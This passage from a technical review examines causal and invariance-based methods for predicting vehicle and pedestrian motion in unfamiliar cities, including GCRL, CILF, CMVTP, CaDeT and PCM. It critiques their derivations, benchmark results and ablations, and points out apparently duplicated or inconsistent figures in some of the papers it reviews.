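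Motion prediction is closer to the cases where Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to help. The future path is a later part of the same recording as the past track, not a label someone assigned after looking at that track, and hidden factors such as local habits or traffic lights can change how the two relate. DomainBed is therefore weak evidence that the penalties would fail on driving data. But these hidden factors also bring real changes of style, and in the simulated crowds the penalty alone handled such changes no better than ordinary training.

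Another reply, from *Moment Alignment* (2025), is that choosing a model's settings with data from the test environment is more realistic, since few developers would deploy a model without trying it on some local data. This is plausible for self-driving cars, which companies usually test in a city before offering rides there. However, choosing settings this way weakens the claim to robustness in unseen places, and a developer with local recordings could also use them to retrain part of the model.

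*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the case for equal error more precise by proving that a related training method converges to the most accurate model among those with the same error in every environment, provided such a model exists. It also gives conditions under which that model is the causal one. The assumption of equal error is doubtful for driving, because motion is harder to predict in some places than in others. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance on philosophical grounds, as a mark of what is true across many distributions, not just one. This defence supports the aim but doesn't answer the objections about too few environments or the approximation.

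The recent practical evidence comes from other fields. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, describes the gradient penalty as difficult to optimise and the variance penalty as generally more stable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, cites earlier work on language in which the gradient penalty improved little on ordinary training. It adds that the benefit depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious cue is. It also describes a possible improvement, limiting how much information the features can carry, which gave more consistent probabilities across sources.

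None of these newer works tests either penalty on vehicles in an unfamiliar city. A convincing test would need many combinations of training and test places, because a penalty can succeed in one city by chance if the cues there happen to change in a way that suits it. Westny and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, note that studies of transfer in trajectory prediction usually cover only a few pairs of source and target datasets.

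## Latent-variable models of stable and changing factors

Invariance penalties discourage a network from using anything whose effect varies between places, even when the variation reflects real differences in driving style. Latent-variable models are designed to keep this information but store it separately. They assume that hidden (latent) factors shape both a road user's past track and its future path, and that some of these factors are the same everywhere while others vary from place to place. A network estimates both kinds from the past track, and the forecast averages over their possible values. In a new city, only the part that varies between places should need correction.

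### The adjustment formula

*Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* applies this idea to pedestrians with a method called GCRL. Its causal graph has five variables: the past track X, the future path Y, a stable factor Z, a changing factor S and the environment E. Arrows run from Z and S to both X and Y, from X to Y, and from E to S. Z and S therefore confound the effect of X on Y through the back-door paths X ← Z → Y and X ← S → Y.

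The aim is to find how the future in environment e would be distributed if someone set the past track by hand. The rules of probability allow this to be written as an average over the hidden factors:

p(Y | do(X), e) = ∫∫ p(Y | do(X), s, z, e) · p(s, z | do(X), e) ds dz

Setting X by hand does not alter its causes, so the second term is simply p(s, z | e). The graph has no link between S and Z, and Z does not depend on the environment, so this term splits into p(s | e) · p(z). In the first term, fixing s and z closes both back-door paths, so do(X) can become plain X. The environment affects the future only through S, so e drops out as well. The result is

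p(Y | do(X), e) = ∫∫ p(Y | X, s, z) · p(s | e) · p(z) ds dz

This is the formula from the traffic-light example, with two hidden confounders instead of one visible one.

An ordinary forecast uses the same first term but weights the factors by their probability given the observed track. In an invented example, half the drivers at a junction are hurried and half are cautious. Hurried drivers approach fast 80 per cent of the time, and cautious ones 20 per cent. After a fast approach, a hurried driver goes through an amber light 90 per cent of the time and a cautious one 30 per cent. A fast approach raises the probability that the driver is hurried from 50 to 80 per cent, so the ordinary forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The adjustment formula keeps both weights at a half and gives 0.60. The table compares the two forecasts at junctions with a different mix of drivers.

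| Hurried drivers | Correct forecast after a fast approach | Ordinary forecast from training | Adjusted forecast from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (training) | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 78% | 60% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The adjusted forecast is more accurate where few drivers are hurried, but less accurate where most are. Knowing the share of hurried drivers at the new junction would not fix this, since the formula would then give 36 per cent in the second row and 84 per cent in the third. Robustness can therefore improve only through learning the right factors and finding out how the changing one is distributed in the new place.

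### Inferring the factors

GCRL estimates the factors with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder turns a past track x into probability distributions q(s | x) and q(z | x) over the factors. The decoder takes values drawn from these distributions, reconstructs the past track and forecasts the future one. Computing the exact probability of a track would mean summing over every possible combination of factors, so training raises a lower bound on it instead:

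log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | s, z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(s | x) ‖ p(s))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, to keep the inferred factors close to their priors, the distributions assumed before seeing the track. A separate part of the loss rewards accurate forecasts.

In this loss, the two factors differ only in their priors. The prior for Z has one cluster, and the prior for S has several, which are supposed to correspond to environments. However, the final loss contains no location labels, and the researchers used five clusters for the four training locations of ETH-UCY. With two or seven clusters, the error changed by less than 1 per cent.

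The network also departs from the formula by weighting the factors by what it inferred from the track instead of by their priors. The two agree only if the inferred distributions equal the priors for every track. The researchers report that both divergence terms converged to zero on ETH-UCY. Taken literally, that would mean the inferred factors were the same for every pedestrian and contained no information about anyone's style. If the factors do contain such information, the network's average is closer to an ordinary forecast than to the effect of an intervention.

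### How well GCRL works

The researchers repeated Liu and colleagues' test with an artificial noise cue, training at cue strengths from 1 to 8. The table gives ADE in metres at the held-out "eth" location, with STGAT as the base model.

| Training | Strength 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Counterfactual subtraction | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
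| Gradient penalty, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

GCRL's error does not change at all, but ordinary STGAT without the extra input, which the cue cannot affect, scores 0.80 at this location.

Without the artificial cue, GCRL does no better than its base model, STGAT, on real unfamiliar locations. Its ADE averaged over the five held-out locations of ETH-UCY is 0.54 metres, compared with 0.50 for STGAT. It is worse in two locations, equal in two and better by a centimetre in one.

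The results on simulated crowds are more favourable. When the distance that people keep from one another changed, GCRL's error was on average 8.8 per cent lower than that of Liu and colleagues' method. GCRL's error was measured on the best of 100 paths generated for each pedestrian, and the researchers do not say whether the competing method had the same allowance. After both models had adapted to a new distance using between 64 and 384 tracks, GCRL's advantage grew to 34.3 per cent, although the researchers adjusted only the weights of its clusters. This fits the method's design, in which one part adapts while the rest stays fixed. But only one factor changed in the simulation, and the researchers knew what it was.

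The network was trained five times from different random starting points to check whether it learned the same factors each time. After allowing for any linear rescaling or mixing, the correlation between runs was 0.956 for the changing factor, S, and 0.049 for the stable factor, Z. The runs therefore learned much the same S but unrelated versions of Z, the factor that should transfer unchanged to a new place.

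Z was still useful for prediction. At a distance of 0.6 metres, the full model had an ADE of 0.087 metres, compared with 0.105 using only Z and 0.219 using only S. Z evidently summarises something about the track, but nothing shows that it represents physical laws or social norms. The researchers suggest that tracks alone lack the necessary information. For example, a network would need information about obstacles to learn that people avoid them.

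### Why hidden factors are hard to identify

The trouble is partly mathematical. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone cannot determine which independent hidden factors produced them. Suppose the true factors are a and b, two independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve. Now define

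u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The rotated variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and b. A decoder that first converts u and v back into a and b produces exactly the same data, so no amount of data can show which pair is real. If a were a stable factor and b a changing one, u and v would each mix the two. The theorem also covers other distributions and allows infinitely many such substitutions. GCRL's test would have corrected for a simple rotation like this one, so its stable factor must differ between runs by more than a simple rotation.

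Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. They also did not find that better-separated factors reduced the data needed for later tasks.

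Recovering the factors therefore takes extra assumptions or information. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows that a fixed prior leaves the factors undetermined and that an additional observed variable, such as a time index, can help. Site labels are one such variable. If the distribution of b differs between sites but that of a does not, the distributions of both mixtures, u and v, will differ, and the simplest explanation is that only one true factor changed.

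*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that 2n + 1 sufficiently different sites are enough to recover each of n changing factors, up to their order and scale. With the eleven sites in INTERACTION, this guarantee could cover at most five changing factors. GCRL gives S eight dimensions on ETH-UCY, for which the guarantee would need 17 sites instead of four. However, GCRL relies on a different theorem about clustered priors.

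The conditions are hard to meet in traffic. The factors must be independent of one another within each site, and the observations must determine them completely. Kong and colleagues also assume that the quantity to be predicted has the same distribution everywhere, but the share of cars that turn left differs between junctions. Their method also uses unlabelled data from the new site, so a car company would need recordings from there before applying it.

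Time order can take the place of site labels. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, proved that hidden factors can be recovered from a sequence if each depends on the previous moment in a sufficiently distinctive way. The proof does not cover factors that are unrelated to their own past, or factors whose randomness is simply added Gaussian noise, a common modelling assumption. It also requires each observation to determine the hidden factors at that moment, but a car's position does not determine where its driver intends to go. A driving style that stays constant throughout a recording would provide little change over time to learn from. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) extends the approach to sequences whose behaviour changes at unlabelled points, again under stated conditions.

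A developer can't use these results to work out how much driving data to collect. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the main guarantees that use an additional variable hold only as the amount of data tends to infinity.

### Three kinds of factor for vehicles

Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to vehicles in *CILF* but avoided the variational approach, which they considered too restrictive. They also split the changing factors into those that influence the driver (traffic density and road type, which vary between places) and those that do not (sensor noise). Driving habits and physical laws make up the stable factor.

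One encoder receives only the target's past track, and the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimisation pushes it towards stable features. A second encoder receives all the inputs, including neighbours and the map, and learns features that are similar within a site and different between sites. A mask labels a fixed share of these features as causal. The mask is trained to make forecasts from the selected features as accurate as possible and forecasts from the rest as poor as possible.

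The mask therefore selects for predictive value, not for causation, and does not solve the red-light problem.

Li and colleagues added CILF to three existing predictors, which received three seconds of motion and forecast the next five. For the first two tests in the table, they held out the largest intersection or roundabout in INTERACTION and trained on other sites of the same type. For the other two, they trained on one roundabout, one merge and one intersection, then tested on the remaining eight sites or on NGSIM. All figures are ADE in metres at unseen sites, without and with CILF.

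| Test | S-LSTM | CS-LSTM | MFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out intersection | 2.25 → 2.22 | 2.37 → 2.34 | 2.21 → 2.12 |
| Held-out roundabout | 3.34 → 3.31 | 3.35 → 3.24 | 3.25 → 3.15 |
| Eight other sites, average | 2.22 → 2.10 | 2.24 → 2.12 | 2.21 → 2.13 |
| NGSIM | 3.42 → 3.27 | 3.60 → 3.50 | 3.58 → 3.54 |

All the errors fell, by 1 to 5 per cent. The consistency is encouraging, but the paper does not report how much the errors vary between training runs, and a difference of three centimetres could easily fall within that variation.

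### Two alignment losses for six predictors

CMVTP, an add-on for existing vehicle predictors developed by He and colleagues, also uses the variational approach. Its derivation follows GCRL's equation by equation, with different letters for the changing factor and the environment. Neither the derivation nor the causal diagram makes clear whether the changing factor is the map or driving style.

The new part is a pair of alignment losses. The add-on has its own decoder, which works from the stable features, and training pulls the original decoder towards it. Let Y_o be the original decoder's forecast, Y_i the add-on's forecast and Y the true path, and let h_o and h_i be the two decoders' internal features. The total loss is

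L = 0.7 · ‖Y_o − Y‖² + 0.3 · ‖Y_o − Y_i‖² + 0.02 · ‖h_o − h_i‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second trains the original predictor to match the add-on's forecasts, and the third trains it to match the add-on's internal features. This matching helps in a new place only if the add-on's features are stable.

The tests follow CILF's design but use six predictors instead of three. The table gives the reduction in ADE, from the predictor that improved least to the one that improved most.

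| Test | Sites seen in training | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out intersection | 5.9–7.4% | 1.3–4.1% |
| Held-out roundabout | 6.8–13.4% | 0.9–3.9% |
| Three training sites, seven others | 3.6–7.5% | 3.7–5.9% |
| INTERACTION to NGSIM | 3.6–7.5% | 1.1–4.8% |

The three training sites are a roundabout, a merge and an intersection, so every type of junction in the third test also appears in training, although He and colleagues present the test as a transfer between junction types. Of these tests, only the transfer to NGSIM's highways involves a new type of road.

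The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 12.75 per cent in unseen scenes, but no unseen site in its tables shows a gain that large. The largest reduction in ADE at these sites is 9.5 per cent, for CS-LSTM at a German roundabout. The text of the earlier CILF paper gives 12.75 per cent as MFP's average gain at roundabouts *seen* in training. MFP's gain at the unseen roundabout was 3.08 per cent.

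In the test with three training sites, 119 of the 120 figures that He and colleagues give for the predictors CS-LSTM, STDAN and DS-STT also match those that Li and colleagues had published for S-LSTM, CS-LSTM and MFP. The matches include a misprint with a comma in place of a decimal point. Both papers tested CS-LSTM, but its results in the later paper are those of S-LSTM in the earlier one. He and colleagues do not cite CILF or explain the match. Separately trained networks would not agree to the centimetre at ten sites, so these results cannot count as independent evidence for CMVTP. The figures for the other three predictors, MMnTP, GRIP++ and S-GAN, have no counterpart in CILF, but they need replication before anyone relies on them.

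### Robustness or a general gain?

Even at face value, the results look more like a general improvement than robustness to unfamiliar places. In the intersection test, the error fell by about 6 to 7 per cent at the training sites but by only 1 to 4 per cent at the unseen one. For DS-STT, average ADE fell from 1.41 to 1.30 metres at the training sites and from 2.37 to 2.34 metres at the unseen site, so the generalisation gap grew from 0.96 to 1.04 metres. The gap grew for five of the six predictors at intersections and for all six at roundabouts.

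A method that removed misleading local cues should produce roughly the opposite pattern. Accuracy at the training sites would stay level or fall, because those cues work there, and most of the gain would come at unseen sites. CMVTP's extra decoder and losses may simply reduce overfitting, as many additions to a training objective do. Researchers could test this by training the same predictors with a second decoder and both alignment losses but without separating stable from changing factors.

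The test with three training sites is somewhat more favourable. The percentage gains are similar at seen and unseen sites, and because errors are larger at the unseen sites, the gap narrows by about three or four centimetres. But a generally better predictor would also show a uniform percentage gain. Under Kong and colleagues' rule, three sites are enough to identify at most one changing factor.

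He and colleagues also tested the parts of CMVTP on DS-STT, training it on NGSIM's US-101 recordings and testing it on those from I-80. Adding the variational module reduced the root-mean-square error five seconds ahead from 3.87 to 3.51 metres, and adding the alignment losses reduced it to 3.42. The error one second ahead hardly changed. The five-second gain is larger than in the other tests, but without US-101 errors for comparison, it is unclear whether the method helps more on the unfamiliar road than on the familiar one.

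Among more recent methods, *Beyond Patterns* does not have to identify a hidden confounder, because the map it adjusts for is observed. Wang and colleagues evaluated transfer across nuScenes districts and used a statistical test to confirm that driving behaviour differs between them, but with enough data such a test detects even trivial differences. They present the transfer errors only as a chart and did not repeat the experiment without the causal components. *SC-Mamba* (2026), which separates a driver's intent from driving style, reaches a minADE of 0.73 metres on Argoverse 2, but that standard benchmark does not measure transfer to a new place.

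## Replacing part of the scene features during training

Latent-variable models try to infer the hidden factors behind a track. Feature replacement works directly on the features that the network computes from the scene. It divides them into a "causal" part z_C and a "spurious" part z_S, puts other values in place of the spurious part during training, and penalises any change in the result. In its simplest form, the objective is

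J = ℓ(f(z_C, z_S), y) + λ · D(f(z_C, z_S), f(z_C, z̃))

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, z̃ is the replacement and D measures how much the forecast changes. If the division is right, the network learns to ignore the spurious part, and a new city that alters only this part leaves the forecasts intact. Unlike an invariance penalty, the method does not need to know which city each example came from.

Two vehicle predictors, CaDeT (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) and the Physics-guided Causal Model, or PCM (Zong and colleagues), replace part of the scene features during training. CaDeT learns which lanes and road users to treat as causal, whereas PCM reserves a fixed half of its map features.

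### Two attention maps

CaDeT represents a scene as a graph in which lanes and road users are nodes. For each node, an attention layer gives every neighbouring node a relevance score s and turns the scores into two sets of weights:

α_C = softmax(s), α_S = softmax(−s)

Softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to one. Three neighbours with scores of 1, 0 and −1 get causal weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and spurious weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The network uses each set of weights to compute a summary of the neighbours.

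Every neighbour contributes to both parts, although Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call them disjoint. The network also adds the node's own features to both summaries, and after each layer it passes on the sum of the two summaries. The model has six layers, so the last causal summary draws on features that already contain the spurious summaries of earlier layers. CaDeT uses only the causal summary for the final forecast, but this does not exclude what the model has labelled spurious.

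The replacements are altered copies of the spurious summary. For each summary z, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses the variation within the training batch to estimate how far each might plausibly shift. It then draws a new mean μ* and a new standard deviation σ*, and sets

z̃ = σ* · (z − μ)/σ + μ*

If a summary is 1, 1, 5 and 5, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. With a new mean of 4 and a new standard deviation of 3, the summary becomes 1, 1, 7 and 7. The pattern of low and high values stays the same, so the change may have little effect on a network that relies on the pattern alone.

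Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use 1,000 replacements and penalise the variance of the error across them. This is similar to the variance penalty described earlier, but with altered copies in place of cities. Because the penalty compares errors rather than the forecasts themselves, it can miss a change that moves a path from one metre too far left to one metre too far right. They report that the additions increase the time per training batch only from 183 to 201 milliseconds.

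Most of this design also appears in DIDA, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Dynamic Graph Neural Networks Under Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*. DIDA predicts new links in changing networks, such as which scientists will write papers together. It has the same pair of attention maps and variance penalty. The main difference is that DIDA takes its replacement features from other nodes and moments in the data, while CaDeT generates them from estimated statistics.

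### CaDeT under attack and in new cities

CaDeT predicts accurately on ordinary test data. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, its minADE over six paths is 0.67 metres, against 0.65 for QCNet, the best single model in the comparison, and its minFDE is 1.24 metres, against 1.29. On Waymo's data, it has a lower minADE than MTR (0.545 metres against 0.605) with about an eighth of the parameters. Its mean average precision is worse (0.390 against 0.413), so it seems to assign probabilities to its paths less well.

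The first robustness test was an adversarial attack, in which an optimiser with full access to the network made small changes to the recorded tracks to worsen the forecast. Targeted attacks maximised minADE, and non-targeted attacks had other objectives. The only comparison model was Forecast-MAE, which first learns to fill in hidden parts of a scene. The table gives minADE in metres on Argoverse 2's validation data, with the increase in brackets.

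| Training data | Model | No attack | Targeted | Non-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Forecast-MAE | 0.712 | 0.879 (+23%) | 0.755 (+6%) |
| 100% | CaDeT | 0.701 | 0.841 (+20%) | 0.737 (+5%) |
| 80% | Forecast-MAE | 0.733 | 0.924 (+26%) | 0.863 (+18%) |
| 80% | CaDeT | 0.721 | 0.859 (+19%) | 0.822 (+14%) |
| 50% | Forecast-MAE | 0.761 | 1.177 (+55%) | 1.167 (+53%) |
| 50% | CaDeT | 0.759 | 0.918 (+21%) | 0.886 (+17%) |

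With all the training data, the two models are almost equally robust. The large difference appears only with half the data, which suggests that CaDeT helps here mainly by reducing overfitting.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the average absolute change per scene, which Roelofs and colleagues introduced and which shows a wider gap. But eight of their twelve figures for it are impossible given the average errors they report. An average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the change in the average, yet for CaDeT under targeted attack, with all the training data, they report a per-scene change of 0.087 metres and a rise in average error of 0.140 metres. At least one set of numbers must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper defines.

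The second test is closer to the problem of predicting motion in unfamiliar places. The researchers trained both models on data from Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested them on data from Argoverse 2's other three cities. For comparison, they also report results with the original training and validation data, which cover all six cities.

| Model | Unseen cities, minADE | Seen cities, minADE | Unseen, miss rate | Seen, miss rate |
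|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | 0.897 m | 0.837 m | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| CaDeT | 0.638 m | 0.713 m | 0.157 | 0.168 |

CaDeT's error in the unseen cities is 29 per cent lower than Forecast-MAE's, a far larger gain than any that CILF or CMVTP achieved at unseen junctions. But CaDeT also did better in cities it had never seen than after training on all six. The unseen cities might be easier, although Forecast-MAE did worse in them. After full training, Forecast-MAE's error on the validation data is 0.712 metres in the attack test but 0.837 metres here, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the 0.712 figure is right, the two models are equally accurate in familiar cities. The result needs replication because of these discrepancies and because it rests on one rival model and one division of the cities.

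The third test repeated the deletion of non-causal agents from Waymo scenes. CaDeT's error changed by 0.026 metres per scene, or 8 per cent of its original error. The error of MTR, the steadiest of the other models, changed by 0.075 metres, or 20 per cent. When CaDeT was trained on only half the data, its error still changed by just 11 per cent. These are the most convincing robustness results because the test uses human labels and several competing models. However, the researchers do not report what happens when the *causal* agents are deleted, so CaDeT's stability may partly reflect a weaker response to neighbours in general.

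The CaDeT paper also does not run any of the three tests on its network without the causal parts. Its ablations, which remove one component at a time, measure only ordinary accuracy on Argoverse 2's validation data.

| Version | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network alone | 0.93 m | 1.57 m |
| With two attention maps | 0.88 m | 1.48 m |
| With maps and random swaps between agents and moments | 0.80 m | 1.37 m |
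| With maps and estimated statistics, same moment only | 0.77 m | 1.33 m |
| With maps and estimated statistics, same agent only | 0.75 m | 1.29 m |
| Full CaDeT | 0.71 m | 1.22 m |

The type of replacement matters, since estimated statistics work better than swaps. But the total improvement of 24 per cent on familiar data is surprising for a method meant to remove misleading cues. As with CMVTP, it looks more like the effect of a general remedy for overfitting. The starting point was also weak, since the network's error without the causal parts is far above the 0.712 metres of Forecast-MAE.

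### What ties the label to a cause

CaDeT's objective does not require the causal part to contain causes. The ordinary loss rewards any cue in that part that improves the forecast, and the penalty applies only to the effect of the other part. A network can therefore achieve a low loss and no penalty by putting every useful cue, including coincidental ones, into the causal part and ignoring the other part. In the red-light example, a neighbour whose braking coincides with the target's would get a high attention score because its braking helps predict the target's motion.

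The network can also mistake causal features for spurious ones and vice versa. In the earlier example with two cues, the lane arrow is wrong in 25 per cent of scenes everywhere, while the neighbour's movement is wrong in 15 per cent of the pooled training scenes but 90 per cent in city C. A network that classifies features by accuracy will treat the neighbour's movement as causal and the arrow as spurious. Replacing the arrow with one from a random scene, while keeping the recorded outcome, then makes the arrow wrong half the time. The neighbour's movement is still wrong in only 15 per cent of cases, so training on the altered data makes the network rely on it even more.

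*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for classifying graphs, using the same error rates. It also shows that no method can guarantee a good division without two further assumptions. The first is that the reliability of each spurious cue differs between at least two training environments. The second, needed when nobody has recorded which environment each example came from, is that the stable cue and the spurious one are not equally informative. Suppose one cue is wrong in 20 per cent of cases in both of two cities, and another is wrong in 10 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. In equal amounts of pooled data, both are wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and no algorithm can identify the stable one.

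Their proof concerns swaps between examples, as in DIDA. CaDeT's altered copies keep more of the original features, which should limit the damage if the division is reversed but does not help the network find the correct division. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a method that swaps the estimated spurious parts of graphs performed about as well as ordinary training.

DIDA's results are better. Zhang and colleagues gave a dataset of scientific collaborations an extra feature that was strongly related to future links in training but only weakly in the test. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a real future link above a false one. When the relationship in training was at the weakest of three levels, DIDA scored 85 per cent and the best competing method 73 per cent. At the strongest level, they scored 73 and 67 per cent. Replacement can therefore reduce reliance on an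 added cue, although DIDA's decline suggests that a strong enough cue still affects its predictions.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not run such a test with vehicles. They also did not report whether the agents with high causal weights were the ones that people had marked in Waymo's scenes. That would have been a more direct check, and they already had the human labels, which they used to decide which agents to delete.

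### Noise in half of the map features

PCM uses a simpler division that applies only to the map. A small network encodes the nearby lanes as vectors of 240 numbers. Zong and colleagues designate the first half of the features as invariant between cities and the second half as variable. In training, the model makes one forecast Y from the original features and another, Ỹ, after random draws from a standard bell curve have replaced the second half. Vehicle tracks stay the same in both. With ℓ as the usual loss against the true path, the objective is

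J = ℓ(Y) + ℓ(Ỹ) + λ · ‖Y − Ỹ‖²

Unlike CaDeT's penalty, the last term compares the forecasts themselves, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

This replacement trains the network to forecast without the second half of the map features, but it does not control what the encoder stores in the first half. Suppose that in the training city a car's sideways position depends on the curvature of the lane, r, and on a local effect of lane width, w, so that y = r + 0.5w. The encoder can store the whole sum in the first half and nothing useful in the second. The forecasts with the original and replaced features are then identical and correct, whatever the noise. In a city where lane width has no such effect, the forecast is wrong by 0.5w, even though it uses only the features meant to be invariant.

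The nuScenes experiment used training data from Pittsburgh alone, so a comparison between cities could not have revealed which map features vary. If the noise helps, it may do so by narrowing the map encoding to about 120 useful numbers instead of 240. A smaller encoder might have the same effect.

The other part of PCM is a decoder based on the bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel:

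ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v/L) · tan δ, v̇ = a

Here x and y are the position, θ is the heading, v is the speed, L is the distance between the wheels, δ is the steering angle and a is the acceleration. A dot over a variable means its rate of change. A stationary car cannot turn. At 10 metres per second, with L at 2.8 metres, a steering angle of two degrees turns the car by about seven degrees per second.

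PCM keeps only part of this physics. Small networks output the rate of turn and the acceleration directly from the car's position, heading and speed, so a stationary car can turn on the spot. The equations still make the car move in the direction it faces. The model produces six sensible initial paths in this way, then adjusts them using attention to the scene and passes them through a final layer, whose forecasts need not obey the equations.

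### Pittsburgh to nuScenes, Waymo to nuPlan

Zong and colleagues tested PCM without any training on the target dataset. In the first experiment, they trained models on 35,058 scenes from Pittsburgh and tested them on nuScenes. In the second, they trained on a random tenth of Waymo's training scenes and tested on 20,756 nuPlan scenes. The models received 21 time steps of history and predicted the next 60. Results are averages over three training runs, with minADE in metres.

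| Model | nuPlan to nuScenes, minADE | Miss rate | Waymo to nuPlan, minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | 0.897 | 0.398 | 0.720 | 0.315 |
| Wayformer | 1.036 | 0.469 | 0.745 | 0.317 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.159 | 0.602 | 0.936 | 0.407 |
| AutoBot | 1.197 | 0.465 | 0.851 | 0.340 |
| MTR | 1.360 | 0.600 | 0.791 | 0.394 |

PCM has the lowest error in both experiments. Its minADE is 13 per cent below Wayformer's on nuScenes, but only 3 per cent below it on nuPlan, where the miss rates are nearly the same. Zong and colleagues suggest that with enough training data, ordinary predictors may already learn much that transfers. PCM takes 37 milliseconds per forecast, compared with Wayformer's 14, but is still fast enough to use in a car.

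The larger gain, on nuScenes, appears to come from a very small test. The nuScenes test split has 150 scenes, and all eight miss rates in PCM's ablations on nuScenes correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 150, which suggests one target vehicle per scene. With so few cases, a miss rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points. PCM's advantage over AutoBot, the runner-up on this measure, is less than seven points. The nuPlan test is more than a hundred times larger, so its smaller gain is more reliable.

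The paper does not report the models' errors on new scenes from the training cities, so readers cannot calculate a generalisation gap or tell whether PCM is particularly good on unfamiliar streets or a better predictor everywhere.

### Reading the ablation

Zong and colleagues removed each main part of PCM in the nuScenes experiment.

| Version | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 1.484 m | 3.907 m | 0.667 |
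| Physics decoder alone | 1.031 m | 2.652 m | 0.400 |
| Map split alone | 1.010 m | 2.526 m | 0.453 |
| Both | 0.853 m | 2.012 m | 0.353 |

The map split and the physics decoder contribute about equally. Each reduces the error by almost a third when added alone. By the Shapley formula used earlier, the map split accounts for 0.326 metres of the total 0.631-metre improvement and the physics decoder for 0.305.

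Without either part, PCM performs much worse than Wayformer, which also lacks both. Adding either part alone brings PCM only to about Wayformer's level. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from making up for a weak base network, as with CaDeT.

The full model's error is 0.853 metres in the ablation but 0.897 metres in the main comparison. The paper does not explain the difference, although the ablation may show a single run and the main table an average of three. The difference of 0.044 metres is larger than PCM's advantage over Wayformer on nuPlan, which is 0.025 metres. This does not cancel the advantage, because the test sets differ, but the paper does not report the spread between runs, which would show whether the advantage is meaningful.

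The results also depend strongly on the share of map features designated as invariant.

| Share kept | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.115 m | 0.533 |
| 40% | 0.999 m | 0.480 |
| 50% | 0.853 m | 0.353 |
| 60% | 0.972 m | 0.493 |
| 80% | 1.012 m | 0.487 |

Nearly all the benefit of the split appears at 50 per cent. At 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the error is only 0.02 to 0.06 metres below that of the physics decoder alone, and at 20 per cent it is higher. Zong and colleagues explain that too small a share leaves too little room for the map, while too large a share lets city-specific content into the invariant half. That would explain a gradual change in error around the best share, but not why moving from 120 protected numbers to 144 adds 21 misses in 150 scenes. Chance probably accounts for part of the peak in benefit, which is smaller but still present in the three-run average of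 0.897 metres.

The researchers examined these shares and the penalty weight λ on nuScenes, the dataset they then used to measure transfer. For λ they chose 1, the largest of five values. A developer entering an unknown city could not tune the model this way. The nuPlan experiment is a fairer test if it used the same settings, and its gain was much smaller.

The results for λ include a partial control, because with λ at zero the model still trains on forecasts made from noisy map features through the term ℓ(Ỹ). The error was considerably higher at zero than at any positive value, and changed little among the positive values. Penalising disagreement between the two forecasts therefore reduces the error more than noise alone does, at least on this small test. This doesn't show that the protected features are causal, because an agreement penalty can also help when noise is added to randomly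 chosen features.

### Plain noise as a control

Neither paper compares its method with plain dropout or with noise applied to all the features. Dropout, one of the most common remedies for overfitting, sets randomly chosen internal features to zero during training. The version of CaDeT with random swaps is the closest to a control in either paper, but it keeps the causal attention maps and replaces only the part labelled spurious. Zong and colleagues also tested Forecast-MAE and RMP, two predictors that learn from randomly masked scenes, and both did worse than PCM. However, both differ from PCM in network and training, so their results cannot show how random masking would affect PCM.

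The omission matters because noise can improve results in unfamiliar conditions without any causal division. CaDeT takes its replacement formula from *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to all of an image network's features, without separating causes from coincidences or adding a penalty. On PACS, the set of photographs and drawings mentioned earlier, average accuracy on unseen image styles rose from 79.0 to 84.1 per cent. In another test, the network learned to label each pixel of street scenes from a video game and was then tested on photographs of real streets, where its score for overlap with the correct labels rose from 37.0 to 43.1 per cent. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues could have applied the same formula to all of CaDeT's features and measured how much of the improvement remained.

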